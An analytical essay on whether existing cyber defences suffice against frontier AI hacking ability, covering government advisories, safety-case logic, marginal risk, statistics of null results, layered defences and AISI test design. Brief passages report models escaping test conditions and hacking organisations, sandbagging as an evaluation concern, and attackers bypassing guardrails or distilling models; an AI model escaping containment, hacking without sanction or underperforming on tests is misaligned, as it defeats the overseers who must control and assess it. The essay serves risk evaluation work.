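# When frontier AI risk evaluations conclude that existing defences suffice, and how to test that conclusion

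## What evaluators and security agencies have said about existing defences

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Some of their capabilities would help a criminal or a hostile state, so governments, private firms and the developers test new models for dangerous skills, mainly in hacking and biology. These tests, known as risk evaluations, measure, for example, the share of hacking tasks a model completes or how much better novices do at a laboratory task with its help. But ministers and company boards usually want to know whether existing defences will suffice.

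Existing controls are defences already in use outside the AI model, such as software updates, rules about who may log in to what, programs that monitor computers for intruders, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A sufficiency claim is the statement that, with certain existing controls in place, a new AI capability leaves risk within a certain limit. Anyone who makes this claim has to name the controls and the capability, and define the limit with a figure or standard.

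In 2026, measured AI hacking ability rose quickly while official advice hardly changed. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By December AISI had built a much harder network with no deliberate weakness in it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

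Between those two results, agencies in several countries gave organisations roughly the same advice they had given for years. The plainest wording came on 15 April in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders from Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight, and recommended "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". The letter opens by warning that the way businesses respond must change, but the ministers wanted more attention and wider uptake rather than new defences. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, get their companies certified in the basics, and sign up for a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the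 part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence.

### What the basics are

The certificate the ministers had in mind is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme built on five technical controls. A firm must put firewalls between its systems and the internet, configure its machines securely by removing default passwords and unused software, install security updates promptly, limit each account to the access its user needs, and run protection against malicious software. The scheme is based on the idea that most intruders use a few ordinary routes. Kendall and Jarvis name outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups as the weaknesses behind most successful attacks, and they describe the scheme as protection against the most common attacks.

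None of the five controls requires a firm to monitor its network for an intruder who has already got in, or to rehearse recovering from an attack. New Zealand's ten minimum standards for government agencies, reproduced in NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), include detecting unusual behaviour, recovering data and planning a response. AISI counts comprehensive logging among the basics. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes Australia's baseline, the Essential Eight, and began consulting on changes to it on 15 June 2026. Agencies that tell organisations to get the basics right can therefore mean different controls, so anyone testing whether the basics are enough has to choose a list first.

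### Four readings of the same advice

A business leader who hears that the basics remain the right defence against AI-driven attack could take it to mean any of the following:

(a) The basics are the best measure available.

(b) Organisations with the basics in place fare better than organisations without them.

(c) With the basics in place, risk stays within a tolerable limit.

(d) The model therefore needs no further restriction.

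Only (c) is a sufficiency claim. It also supports (d) less well than it appears to, because (c) concerns organisations that have basic defences in place, while a model's release affects everybody. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion" that are more vulnerable. A capability that certified firms easily withstand could still do great damage to other organisations.

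Most of the official wording supports (a). On 23 April, NCSC New Zealand advised in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that "the best line of defence remains effective security controls". A technical director at the British NCSC, identified only as Kate, similarly told Grant Powell in an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that "the most effective defence remains unchanged: doing the basics well". Both statements rank defences against one another, and the best available defence can still fail often. The New Zealand agency seems to have had that in mind, since it also suggested that senior leaders ask whether their programme for handling software flaws needs to change and how the programme would cope with more frequent patching.

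Kate gave Powell a reason to expect basic controls to remain useful. She said attackers were using AI mainly to work faster, and the NCSC had not seen a material rise in the sophistication of attacks. Many AI-linked attacks still succeeded through avoidable flaws, she said, and some that appeared to rely on AI-written code had failed quickly because the attackers lacked expertise. This reasonable argument would explain why old controls work against new attackers, but it rests on how attackers behaved up to the time of the interview. In the tests whose results AISI published in December, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which Constantin says AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. If attackers start using models in that way, the premise that attacks have not become materially more sophisticated will no longer hold, and the case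 for basic controls will need other support.

Insurance data support the comparative claim in (b). NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that businesses with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Kendall and Jarvis relied on the same kind of comparison when they called certified organisations significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident. In a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judged that firms which had underinvested in the fundamentals were likely to become "progressively more exposed". The signatories also held that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, but added in a note at the bottom that they intended no new expectations of firms.

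The insurance figure is impressive, but it does not justify inferring (c) from (b). Firms that get certified are probably more careful in other ways, which may account for some of the 92% reduction. The figure also predates the models in question. And because it is a ratio, it does not show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim in a given year, compared with 8 in every 1,000 certified firms. If AI made successful attacks five times as common in both groups, those numbers would rise to 500 and 40. Certified firms would still be 92% less likely to claim, but their own risk would have grown fivefold.

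### The texts that come closest to a sufficiency claim

One official text does read like (c). On 4 June NCSC New Zealand told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models "to stay protected", and that effective readiness "is achieved through implementation of existing cyber security mitigations and practices". The agency had adapted the wording from an Australian advisory, which also included the phrase about staying protected. But there the Australian Government called the consistent application of fundamentals its "most effective defence", which again is a ranking. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* shows that the Australian advice was about what agencies should spend effort on first. Officials who had read about Mythos were wondering whether they needed it, and were told they did not.

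The sentence is sensible as an answer about purchasing, but as a forecast that existing mitigations will keep risk tolerable, it has no stated limit or supporting evidence. The same agency undercut it two weeks later. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for network defenders dated 18 June, repeats the line about effective controls being the best defence but also advises that "organisations should assume that they will be compromised". It explains that some attacks through zero-days (flaws with no patch yet) would be hard to prevent or even detect, and that AI was shortening the time left to patch publicly known flaws.

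Four days after that, six agency heads from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed a joint call to action, which the American NSA published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The heads of the British and New Zealand centres were among them. They called on organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents. These actions, they wrote, are "not new, but are now urgent". They were blunter than the April texts about the limits of such measures, writing that "Breaches will occur" and that "It is not enough to have controls", because leaders had to be confident that the controls would perform in a real incident. They also told defenders to adopt AI, which goes beyond most lists of basic measures.

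An admission that breaches will occur does not strictly contradict (c), since the tolerable limit can be above zero. ASD (2026) had made a similar admission on 9 April, when it advised that no mitigation strategy gives complete protection but that a strong baseline would "materially reduce" risk. None of these texts sets the limit by stating how many breaches, or how bad, would count as the basics having failed. ASD (2026) came closest on 5 August, when it warned company directors that the new capabilities "may rapidly invalidate" their organisations' current risk tolerance, which is fairly direct evidence against (c). By 1 December the British agency was using similar language in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

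### Controls on the network and safeguards on the model

No agency quoted here endorsed (d). After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test conditions and hacked several organisations, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for such systems to have "strong safeguards" from the start of their development, and for people to monitor them from then on as they run. UKTN reported his statement in *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026), and UK Defence Journal dates it to 4 August.

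Readers probably come away with (d) partly because the April to June texts were written for people who run networks. These people can install a patch but have no say in how Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model. Advice to them naturally leaves out model release, and readers can easily mistake that omission for a judgement. The words "remains" and "unchanged" also contribute, because they describe the advice but sound as though they describe the danger.

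Whitehouse was asking for model safeguards, which, unlike patching and access control, are built around the model itself by its developer. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering for misuse and restricting who gets access. They work only on people who reach the model through the developer, and only until someone bypasses them, whereas a patch protects a server whichever model an attacker uses and whoever runs it. NCSC New Zealand noted in April that guardrails made it harder to turn a flaw into a working attack. By August, ASD was describing attackers who exploited weaknesses in those guardrails, and others who illegally distilled the models by training copies on their output.

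Evaluators can test existing defences separately from a developer's safeguards by switching the safeguards off. In its December study, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and cautioned that the results do not reflect public deployment. The models still faced the network's own defences, so the result is evidence about existing defences. Evidence from public use is harder to interpret. If a capable model has been on sale for six months and attacks have not risen, existing defences may have held, or the developer's safeguards may have stopped the attackers first, in which case the absence of a rise is not evidence about existing defences.

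Residual risk and marginal risk are also easily confused. Residual risk is what remains after controls are in place. Marginal risk is what an AI model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. A hospital with an obsolete operating system that free, widely shared hacking tools can already break into has high residual risk, but a new model may add little. A well-kept network that only a few experts could penetrate has low residual risk, but if a model makes those experts' skills widely available, nearly all of the resulting risk is marginal. An evaluator who finds that a model adds little risk has therefore not shown that anyone is safe, and a firm with tolerable residual risk may still be worse off than before the model came out.

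### Who is in a position to conclude what

AISI limited its April conclusion about Mythos Preview to what it had observed in testing. It found that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI wrote that "we cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended systems. The same page recommends security updates, access controls and Cyber Essentials. This advice is reasonable, but it rests on an inference from general security knowledge that better-defended systems would be harder for the model to attack, which AISI had not yet tested in April.

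The NCSC handles incidents and knows how defences behave in practice, so it is well placed to rank measures and to compare organisations that have them with organisations that don't. But it relies largely on others to learn what models can do. Kate told Powell that responsibility for AI safety testing lies mostly with AISI, that test environments inevitably differ from real operations, and that nobody can realistically test every capability. She concluded that systems should be designed to contain failures when they happen, which she would be unlikely to advise if the basics were known to be enough.

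Private evaluators such as Irregular, a security firm that tests models for their developers, can draw the same sort of conclusion as AISI, within the access the developer allows. Developers know most about their own safeguards and can see how customers use the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it gave the model its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and according to Constantin, AISI said its results supported that rating. The rating describes only the model, and OpenAI cannot see how quickly a regional water company installs updates. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in releasing what it builds.

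Tests cannot determine how much residual risk is acceptable. For a single company, that decision falls to its board. ASD suggested that directors ask management whether they had reviewed their risk tolerance in light of frontier AI, and what assumptions their current assessments rested on. For risks that spread beyond one company, such as the failure of a payment system or a hospital network, the decision belongs to regulators and ministers, but the statements they issued from April to June 2026 did not include a limit on acceptable risk.

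## The logic of the claim and the arithmetic behind it

A control can become more valuable to the firms that have it while the country as a whole suffers more breaches. A simple model shows how:

expected breaches = targets × [share protected × success rate when protected + share unprotected × success rate when unprotected]

The success rate is the share of targets that attackers breach over some period, such as a year. In an invented country with 1,000 firms, 30% have a basic control. Attackers breach 1% of the protected firms and 20% of the others. Then a new AI model comes out, and the rates rise to 2% and 60%.

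| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches among 300 protected firms | 3 | 6 |
| Breaches among 700 unprotected firms | 140 | 420 |
| All breaches | 143 | 426 |
| Factor by which the control cuts a firm's risk | 20 | 30 |

An insurer comparing the two groups would find that reading (b), that organisations with the basics fare better than those without them, holds by a wider margin than before. But total breaches have tripled, and even a protected firm's risk has doubled. Whether (c) still holds depends on the limit. If the government had set it at 200 breaches nationwide, or at a 1.5% risk for each protected firm, the country would have met it before the model came out and missed it afterwards.

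Nearly all the extra breaches hit firms without the control, so an agency would be right to keep recommending it. If every firm adopted it, there would be only 20 breaches, even with the AI model in circulation. To get back to 143 breaches, the country would have to raise coverage from 30% to about 79%. "Existing controls suffice" is therefore ambiguous, because the control may be good enough even though too few firms have it.

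The formula counts every breach equally, whether the victim is a bakery or a hospital. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on how to estimate and regulate AI risk, instead defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period, so an outcome counts for more if it is more likely or more harmful. Risk in this sense changes with the conditions of deployment, so it is not a property of a model "considered in isolation". For example, the same model would cause 20 breaches in a country where every firm had the control and 600 in one where none did.

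Real figures for the formula are hard to get. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate every parameter for a world without language models, then estimating what the models add. An evaluator who skips the first stage cannot tell 143 breaches from 426.

### The inability argument

Tests of AI models supply only a little of what the formula needs, because they measure what a model can do, not how many firms have working defences. For years developers drew conclusions about risk from test results by arguing that the model lacked the skill to do harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument in full for cyber attack. A safety case, long used in nuclear power and aviation, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the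 risk from a system is acceptable. The template covers inability, which it defines as the system being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards".

Goemans and colleagues start from the conclusion the developer wants, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They first separate conventional attacks from novel ones. A developer can't test for an attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it has to rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

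For conventional attacks, the developer writes down risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically minded non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer should test at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated skills. If the AI cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones.

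Evaluators cannot test a model on a real power grid, so they choose proxy tasks that are safe to run and on which performance should track the real ability. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Evaluators set a pass mark for each set by measuring how people at different skill levels score. The AI must not raise the non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

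Then the evaluators run the tasks. They have to show that they tried hard to get good performance out of the model by improving the prompts, giving it tools and training it further on examples. They also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. If the model still falls below the pass mark on the puzzles, they infer that it cannot help the non-expert find and exploit flaws, and therefore that this risk model is no cause for concern. If the same is true of the other risk models, they conclude that conventional cyber risk is acceptable.

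Every step in that argument needs a supporting assumption, such as that the puzzles resemble real attacks or that the list of risk models is complete. Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument can fail, which they call defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly at. A hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws and train the model on it, which the evaluators could not do. The template also includes some assumptions without evidence, such as that the evaluators have thought of every reason a model might underperform. It treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation because a developer will be surer of some claims than of others.

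Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew this kind of inference in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new hacking challenges. It solved 12, including 6 of the 8 easy ones and 4 of the 28 medium ones, but none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model "still lacks the skills necessary for real-world operations" and could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor significantly assist a high-impact one.

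An inability argument has one great convenience. The defences of the outside world do not come into it, because a model that cannot break into an undefended system will not break into a defended one either. But it stops working once the model passes the tests, and Mythos Preview has already solved most of AISI's expert-level puzzles. Anyone who still wants to conclude that the risk is acceptable then needs a different argument, which looks something like this:

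1. The model can carry out a certain kind of attack on an undefended target.
2. Certain existing controls, when they work, hold the success rate of that attack below some figure.
3. At least a certain share of the exposed targets have those controls in working order.
4. Expected breaches therefore stay below the limit.

Hacking puzzles are evidence about line 1. Lines 2 and 3 are about defences, and line 3 is about the habits of thousands of organisations that no AI evaluator has tested. If a capability test is the only evidence for a claim that existing defences suffice, lines 2 and 3 are unsupported.

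### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a marginal-risk framework that includes existing defences, such as the spam filter that a phishing email written by AI still has to get past. The framework is designed to assess how much an open model, whose weights anyone can download, adds to the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

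In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the automated discovery of software flaws and judged the added risk low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, and layered defences limited the damage from any one flaw. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. A sufficiency claim made in 2026 needs evidence for these assumptions, and that year's test results make the assumption about the balance much harder to defend.

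Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of marginal risk to cybersecurity as a whole in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They divided an attack into seven steps, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage, and graded AI's effect on each step on a four-point scale: no demonstrated effect, demonstration in research papers, demonstration in real attacks, and large-scale use. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software had so far appeared only in research settings, whereas attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfake fraud, were already happening on a large scale. They judged that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

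The scale is useful for seeing where AI use has been documented. It cannot supply values for the breach model, because it grades whether anyone has documented AI use at a given step, and a step can reach the top grade without attacks becoming more successful. Guo and colleagues also point out that most incident reports disclose only the final damage, which hides what AI contributed along the way.

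Comparing a model with a baseline can also mislead when the baseline is already bad. Suppose free hacking tools had raised the success rates in the invented country to 2% and 60% before the new model came out. The model's marginal risk would then be zero, but the country would still have 426 breaches. The baseline can also drift. If each new model raised expected breaches by 10% over its predecessor, ten releases would take the country from 143 breaches to 371, even though each evaluation could correctly find a small increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and warns against comparing a new model with every other model available, since some widespread models already lack sufficient safeguards.

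*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) prefers marginal risk for threats that existed before AI, such as cyber attacks, but only when measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It also raises the question of whether a company's baseline should include the models it expects competitors to release, since each company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others.

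A comparison made at release also doesn't settle what happens later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that further training by users can weaken a model's safety protections after release. Conventional risk management avoids a drifting baseline by deciding early what counts as acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that sets these criteria during planning, before anyone identifies or analyses a risk.

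### What a run of failures can show

Much of the reassuring evidence about AI models consists of null results, in which the model failed or made no measurable difference. Surgeons face a similar problem when judging the safety of a procedure that has not yet caused a death. Sixty operations without a death are too few to rule out a death rate of several per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates for surgeons a rule from the statistician Hanley. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

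The rule comes from asking how high the true success rate could be before failure on every run became surprising. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, it fails on all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this formula for small medical trials.

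| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Real attackers can also try more than once. At a 5% chance per attempt, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance is 18%. An evaluator who reports 0 successes in 60 runs has therefore not ruled out that a persistent attacker would usually succeed.

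The 22% figure is an upper bound on the true rate, and zero successes in 12 runs does not make a rate that high likely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue against using such upper limits as cautious best guesses, since they can mislead when used in later calculations. They recommend using everything known about the case. If the logs show that a model got stuck at the first step in all 12 runs, the evaluator has good reason to think the true rate is well below 22%. Knowledge of earlier models is less helpful, because earlier models also scored zero on AISI's expert-level puzzles before their successors solved some.

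All these figures assume independent runs, and in practice that assumption can fail in both directions. The 12 hard challenges at Google DeepMind were different tasks in an evaluation of 1,270 runs, which averaged about 25 runs per challenge. If the hard ones got the average number, the model failed about 300 times, and the upper bound on its success rate falls to 1%. But this bound covers only repeated attempts at those same 12 tasks. For a new hard task, the relevant number is still 12, because repeating a task the model cannot do adds little information. That gives a bound of 22%, and only if the 12 are a fair sample of hard tasks.

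The 64% figure can be too high for the same reason. Suppose 5% of firms have a flaw that the model can exploit every time and the other 95% have none. A firm picked at random then has a 5% chance of being breached on the first attempt, and another 19 attempts don't raise that chance. The 64% figure can also be too high if defenders notice a failed attempt and block the attacker. It can be too low if attackers learn from each failure or can pick the easiest of many targets.

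A reader should also ask about more than sample size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on drug safety, suggests asking how thorough the search for harm was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. For AI, the corresponding question is how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. If the model lacked a tool it needed or its budget ran out too early, more runs will not correct the result.

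### Layers that fail together

Security engineers seldom rely on a single control. *Defense in Depth* (2019) shows that a few hard layers can be as strong overall as many softer ones, and in its worked example the best use of a fixed budget is a modest number of medium-hard layers. The usual calculation multiplies the fractions of attackers that each layer lets through. If three layers each let through 10%, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attacker in a thousand, gets past all three.

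Suppose a new AI model helps attackers at all three layers, so that each layer lets through 30% of the attackers who reach it instead of 10%. The share that gets through all three then rises from 0.1% to 2.7%, which is 27 times as many attackers. Someone who tests the layers separately will find only a threefold increase at each one and may not be very worried.

Even this calculation assumes that an attacker who has beaten one layer has no better chance than anyone else at the next. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten is skilled enough to beat all three layers and the other nine cannot beat any of them. Each layer still stops 90% of attackers when tested alone, but the three together also stop only 90%, so 100 attackers in every thousand get through instead of the one that multiplication predicts. An AI model that turns unskilled attackers into skilled ones would weaken all three layers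 at once.

There is some evidence that AI skills apply to more than one layer of defence. Guo and colleagues list work on using AI to guess passwords, get round intrusion detection and two-factor authentication, and write malicious programs. In one study they cite, more than 70% of the AI-written ransomware evaded VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that advanced attacks have been out of most people's reach because finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and deceiving staff each took a lot of time and expertise. AI, they argue, could reduce the time and expertise needed for all three at once.

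Layers can also share a weakness unrelated to the attacker's skill. Kapoor and colleagues mention Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used Intel and ARM processors that exposed a vast number of systems at once. Two security products that run on the same faulty chip are not independent, even if different companies make them.

Multiplying upper bounds causes an error in the opposite direction. If an evaluator multiplies together the 3/*n* limits for each layer, the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5% level, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. The two errors do not cancel in any predictable way, so it is better to test the layers together. Where that is impossible, multiplication is easiest to defend for controls that work by different means. For instance, an offline backup limits the damage from ransomware regardless of how the intruder got in.

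### When attack and defence both grow

Defenders can use AI too, and many people argue that this will eventually work in their favour. The best-known model behind this view comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They imagined software with *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker puts in effort *A* and a defender effort *D*, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses becomes a zero-day. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect this many:

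expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 10 flaws and equal investment on both sides, the attacker gets 0.9 zero-days when each side invests one unit and 2.5 when each invests five. The number falls back to 0.9 at nine units each and reaches zero at ten, because the defender has found every flaw. Equal increases in investment therefore help the attacker at first, while there are still gaps to exploit, and help the defender later, as those gaps run out.

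Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern: (1) attacks on a weak point fail if the defender covers it fully; (2) the defender can afford full coverage everywhere; (3) at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps; and (4) the attack as a whole fails unless it succeeds somewhere. Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. A ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in one another's way, so adding missiles on both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

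A sufficiency claim is about existing controls, so in this model *D* stays fixed while *A* rises. If the defender stays at five units and the attacker goes from one to five to ten, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.5 to 2.5 to 5. The good outcome at ten units each requires the defender to double their effort. The model supports telling defenders to adopt AI, but people who cite it to show that today's defences will be enough have misread it.

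The model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the defender benefits if both sides use similar tools and so find the same flaws. They expect defence to have a decisive advantage in the long run only if defenders can find most of their flaws and do so faster than new ones arrive. The model treats a flaw as harmless once anyone on the defending side has found it, but a firm that has not installed the patch is still exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but the 700 unprotected firms in the invented country have not.

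Later models are less reassuring. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender adds more. A unit of defensive AI can therefore do more good at first than a unit of offensive AI does harm, but the defender can lose this advantage by investing more. The investment isn't necessarily wasted, but each further unit may do less good than the early ones suggested.

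*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) comes closer than any of these to a formal sufficiency condition. In its model, a defender finds and repairs flaws, and an attacker responds. If the defender's existing discovery rate multiplied by its existing repair rate reaches a certain threshold, it has no reason to invest more. Below the threshold, the defender's best choice may be to invest enough to deter the attacker altogether, or to invest something and accept continuing attacks. Because the rates are multiplied, a defender who finds flaws twice as fast but repairs them half as fast is no closer to the threshold. The result only shows when more investment is worthwhile for the defender, and a regulator might not tolerate the remaining risk.

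A general verdict on attack and defence may also be unhelpful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people mean by the balance, including relative spending, the extent of damage and the difficulty of attack, and says that deciding which side it favours is "probably not so useful". A claim that defences suffice needs only a number of breaches and a limit to compare it with.

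### Severe tests

Evidence can agree with a claim without supporting it. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if they fit it and would very probably have fitted it less well had it been false. She calls a test with that property severe. The same standard applies to null results. A test that finds no error indicates that there is none only if it would very probably have found an error had there been one (Mayo, 2004).

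The 12 failed runs illustrate this. Suppose an evaluator claims that a model's success rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the model would still fail 12 independent runs in a row 54% of the time, so the test had a less than even chance of exposing the claim as false. If the evaluator claims only that the rate is below 20%, the same test is fairly severe, because a model with a true rate of 20% would fail all 12 runs just 7% of the time. The 12 failures are therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 20% but poor evidence that it is below 5%.

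By this standard, a test on a simulated network without defenders, such as those AISI reported in April, cannot support the claim that defences hold against a capable model. Even if the model takes over the network, someone can reply that real networks have defences. Since no result would have counted against the claim, neither success nor partial failure in the test is evidence for it.

Mayo also warns against treating a hypothesis as well supported because one rival has done badly. In an example Mayo discusses, seeing a white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it doesn't show that 90% of them are white, since it leaves every other percentage open. Similarly, the insurance figures for certified firms refute the idea that the basics are useless, but not the idea that the remaining risk is too high.

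Not all statisticians accept Mayo's account. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers argue that once the data are in, only the probability of those data under the competing hypotheses matters, not what other results the test could have produced. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that her measure does not stabilise as samples grow unless the threshold for calling a test severe changes with sample size. These disputes affect how to score a close case but make little difference to a test that includes no defences. If its result is equally probable whether real defences hold or fail, a Bayesian will also conclude that the result is no evidence either way.

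A severe test of a sufficiency claim would switch on the controls named in the claim, use a model without its developer's safeguards, have evaluators try hard to make the attack succeed, and set in advance how many breaches would refute the claim. The number of runs needed depends on the maximum attack success rate being claimed. Supporting a rate below 5% per attempt with the usual 95% confidence takes about 60 independent runs without a breach, and supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300.

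## Cyber tests without defenders

When Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in April 2026 how fast AI hacking ability was growing, they relied on AISI tests in which nobody defended the target. AISI uses two kinds of test, short puzzles and simulated networks.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators build a small system with a security weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, behind it. They give the model a computer with hacking tools and tell it to find the flag. The model runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits the right string or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Marking is easy because evaluators only check the string, so a model loses no marks for activity that a defender would easily notice.

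AISI has 95 of these tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They involve skills such as taking apart compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. For the top two tiers, AISI gave each model an average of five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview reached 73% on the expert tasks under these conditions in April. Digital Watch reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The three-point gap between the models is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, because Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two publications.

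Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation. To test whether a model can combine many of them, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must cross machine by machine. A range called The Last Ones imitates a company network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Evaluators record how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes.

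Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. That is not much more than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 over all its attempts. GPT-5.5 later finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI already knew that testing without defenders, or any penalty for setting off alarms, was a limitation. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that one fault of capture-the-flag tasks was that they represented defensive monitoring poorly, and described ranges that would include defensive tools. Fourteen months later, the two ranges in AISI's Mythos Preview evaluation still had no defensive tools, though AISI promised to add them.

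### Why failure can be more informative than success

Suppose a model succeeds in a share *U* of its attempts to break into an undefended network, and in a share *D* when the same network has its defences switched on. Defences normally make a break-in harder, so *D* should be no higher than *U*. An evaluator who finds that *U* is 2% can therefore conclude that *D* is at most 2% without building a defended network, but if *U* is 100%, *D* could be anything from 0% to 100%.

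A model's failure on an undefended range is good evidence that similar defended networks are safe from it, but success shows only that weak targets are exposed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that completing a task conclusively establishes a lower bound on a model's capability, but that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

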